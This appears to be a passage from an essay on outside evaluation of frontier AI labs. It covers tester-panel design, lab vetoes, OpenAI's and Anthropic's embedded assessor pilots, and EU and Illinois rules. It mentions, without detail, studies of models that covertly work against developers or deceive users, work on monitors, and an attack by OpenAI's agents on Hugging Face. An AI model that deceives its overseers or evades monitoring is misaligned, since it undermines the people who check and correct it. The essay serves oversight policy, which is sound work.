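Another design divides testers by hazard. A small, closely vetted panel tests a version without safeguards to see whether it can help with weapons and cyberattacks. A larger and more varied panel tests the version meant for the public for all other hazards. The Pentagon did something similar when it opened its public websites to a crowd of testers and had Synack's vetted researchers test its sensitive systems.

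The possible saving is large. Suppose a lab has ten specialists, who each leak with probability 0.002, and 40 newcomers, who each leak with probability 0.01. A leak from the unguarded model does 100 units of harm, and a leak from the guarded one does 1. These numbers are invented. If all 50 people use the unguarded model, the expected harm is

(10 × 0.002 × 100) + (40 × 0.01 × 100) = 42.

If only the specialists use it, the expected harm is

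(10 × 0.002 × 100) + (40 × 0.01 × 1) = 2.4.

The saving would be smaller if the main secret were the new model's existence or abilities, because both panels would know about those.

The design fails where the two kinds of risk overlap, as in the app that leaked its data in Khmer, so the panels need a way to share leads. If the nurse reports a slang that gets careless answers, the specialists can ask weapons questions in that slang without telling her the results. This lets anyone contribute ideas while keeping dangerous material within the vetted panel.

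The lab also has to decide which risks count as dangerous, which lets it limit scrutiny. It could class an embarrassing problem as dangerous so that only a few people bound by strict contracts could examine it. An outside body could review these decisions without testing the model.

### Letting someone else choose the testers

A lab that adopts all these measures can still choose its own examiners, but in some industries the state chooses them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and a federal bank regulator keeps staff permanently at the largest banks. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, proposes inspectors, but the country being inspected must consent to each one, partly to protect industrial secrets.

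A veto of this kind would reassure a lab that fears spies, but even a small one can change the result. Suppose a third party draws five testers at random from a large pool in which 30% are strong critics of the lab. The chance that the panel includes no critic is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

Now let the lab reject up to two people without giving a reason, with a new draw each time. If it uses its vetoes only on critics, it gets a panel without critics whenever five other people come up before the third critic. The chance of that is

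0.7⁵ × (1 + 5 × 0.3 + 15 × 0.3²) ≈ 0.65.

Letting the lab veto two testers without giving a reason raises the chance of a panel with no critics from about one in six to about two in three. If the lab had to give a security reason that the third party could check, it could still exclude a suspected thief but would find it harder to exclude a critic.

Choosing testers by lottery, as auditors were assigned in Gujarat, prevents anyone from favouring a friend. A lottery would suit a panel testing for ordinary risks, because many people could usefully test a chatbot for bad advice. Few evaluators are qualified to test a model for scheming, so a third party would have to choose them on merit.

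A third party may have its own biases, like the organisers of Team B. Even in a lottery, whoever decides who qualifies to enter has a good deal of power over the result.

### OpenAI's embedded pilots

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would give outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Evaluators would get desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

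OpenAI's announcement ten days later was vaguer. The company said outsiders would assess models during training and might come into its offices for the most sensitive work, but it named no partner and set no terms. The agreements it announced on 16 November cover four organisations with quite different tasks.

| Assessor | Task | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, subject to redaction |
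| Goodfire | Study models' internals to monitor and debug training | Findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Not set out in OpenAI's description of the task |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A report on released models only, subject to redaction |

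Transluce, a non-profit, sets out the terms of one such arrangement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also study selected tests, many transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety arguments. Transluce says this is less access than an employee would have.

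OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The first two checks are ordinary vetting. Screening for conflicts can protect independence by excluding someone with shares in the company, but a lab could also define conflicts broadly enough to exclude a researcher who has worked for a rival or a campaign group. Transluce can take disputes over the pilot's conditions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

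Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Not being paid gives Transluce one less reason to please the company, but it still wants to be invited back, since the two intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027.

The limits on publication are tighter. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could describe most of what Transluce's staff see while working inside OpenAI. Transluce also can't publish any results on internal-only models, so if it finds that an unreleased model deceives its users, it can tell the public only if a released model does the same.

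Two other terms partly make up for this. The Safety and Security Committee receives the complete findings, so OpenAI's managers can't keep a bad result from the people who oversee them. Transluce can tell the public what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to refuse less often, though readers may not be able to tell whether a refusal protected a trade secret or hid a problem.

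Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the limits of its work. Apollo is also protected against redaction of findings merely because they are unfavourable, but Transluce's announcement does not mention such a protection.

Apollo's rules on what OpenAI employees tell it are stricter. It can publish this information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that. The rule is sensible because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong or out of date. But when Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI learns what an employee said and, if the team is small, might guess who said it. After the dismissals in October, some employees may prefer to say nothing.

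METR appears to have more freedom to choose its questions. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, it can set its own priorities within the selected training run and the agreed access. It can sample checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different stages of training) and records of what the monitors caught. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second study, which would examine the monitors. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have let it access and use their models for free.

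Goodfire's role is the least like an independent examination. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work for OpenAI. The work may still make the models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an outside check in the same sense as the other three.

Critics mostly object that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell the company before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and praises the choice of assessors, but notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

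OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". Both sides can be right, because access to a training run is unusually deep even if it covers only a small part of the company. Altman had promised more than a small start, although the lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with one.

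All four organisations specialise in alignment, the inner workings of models or closely related risks. None of the pilots' announced tasks would, for example, lead a tester to ask a model in Portuguese about overdoses. The pilots therefore give outsiders deeper access without adding much viewpoint diversity.

### Anthropic's pledge and progress

Anthropic promised evaluators ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessment teams. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, though Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

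Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and was in early discussions with Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff dealt with the attack by OpenAI's agents, so they might bring different concerns from those of a safety organisation.

The choice of Accenture, a large consulting firm, is harder to reconcile with independence. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Constantin describes Anthropic's share as payment to its own evaluator and adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic wrote that money for evaluation should come from pooled or government sources, which do not exist yet.

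Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company they evaluate or depending on it financially. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so the firm as a whole would survive losing this work. Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the evaluation, could have much more at stake. But Accenture knows how ordinary companies use AI, which may help it notice failures that METR would not look for. Anthropic could keep that advantage and reduce the conflict of interest by having evaluators with no commercial ties review Accenture's conclusions.

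### How the terms compare with GovAI's proposals

The table compares OpenAI's best-documented agreement and Anthropic's most advanced one with the standard the GovAI paper offers.

| | GovAI's proposal | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuous | Six weeks | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge |
| Access | Equal to that of staff doing similar work, with reasons for any refusal | Selected models, tests and records | Employee-like |
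| Public reports | Detailed, at least every three months | One final report, on released models | METR publishes its risk assessments |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and never because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Certain sensitive findings |

Anthropic's arrangement is closer to the proposal on length and access. OpenAI's terms with Transluce match it well on escalation, because serious concerns can reach an oversight committee. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would go further by making one senior employee responsible for the response and having the company publish which recommendations it will adopt. They would also eventually let evaluators take the most serious unresolved cases to a government body.

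The paper favors continuous assessment because a lab's systems change quickly, and a report can be out of date soon after the assessors leave. It also warns that a company that decides when to invite assessors may choose times when it expects good news. Assessors who are always present may become friendly with the people they examine, so the paper suggests rotating staff or having colleagues who do not work at the lab review the findings.

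The paper relies mainly on editorial control, disclosure of conflicts, cooling-off periods and limits on commercial ties to keep evaluators independent. These rules affect how an evaluator behaves once chosen, but a company could follow all of them and still pick the evaluator it finds most agreeable.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Companies that grant access voluntarily can withdraw it, which is a reason to put minimum terms into law.

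### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. Companies can use the Act's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, in addition to running their own tests.

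To qualify, evaluators must be experts in the risk, be skilled and experienced in testing models, have suitable information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets they receive. A specialist organisation can easily meet these conditions. The Brazilian nurse could not meet them alone, because she has no security procedures and little experience of testing models. She could still take part if a qualified organisation recruited her, so the code allows a varied team, but these conditions do not encourage one.

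The company appoints the evaluators. It can go without them if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search. A company that finds nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The code's rules on access are more demanding. According to Charnock and colleagues, companies must give outside evaluators access after release to the model version with the fewest safeguards and to its chain of thought. They infer that evaluators probably need the same access before release.

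Constantin contrasts Anthropic's Accenture deal with Europe's product certification system, in which assessors have no commercial stake in the product. These assessors are less independent than that suggests, because a manufacturer normally chooses its own from a government-approved list and pays them. A similar list for AI testers would guarantee some competence and exclude firms with obvious conflicts of interest, but testers would still have to compete for the labs' business.

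According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Developers must also publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

The Illinois audit checks whether a company complies with the law, not whether its model has flaws. An auditor could confirm that a lab had published and followed its plan for outside testing without checking whether the testers all shared a blind spot. The law requires each developer to "retain a third party" for the audit, so the developer chooses the auditor, as it chooses the evaluators under the European code. Factories in Gujarat also chose their own auditors before the experiment there.
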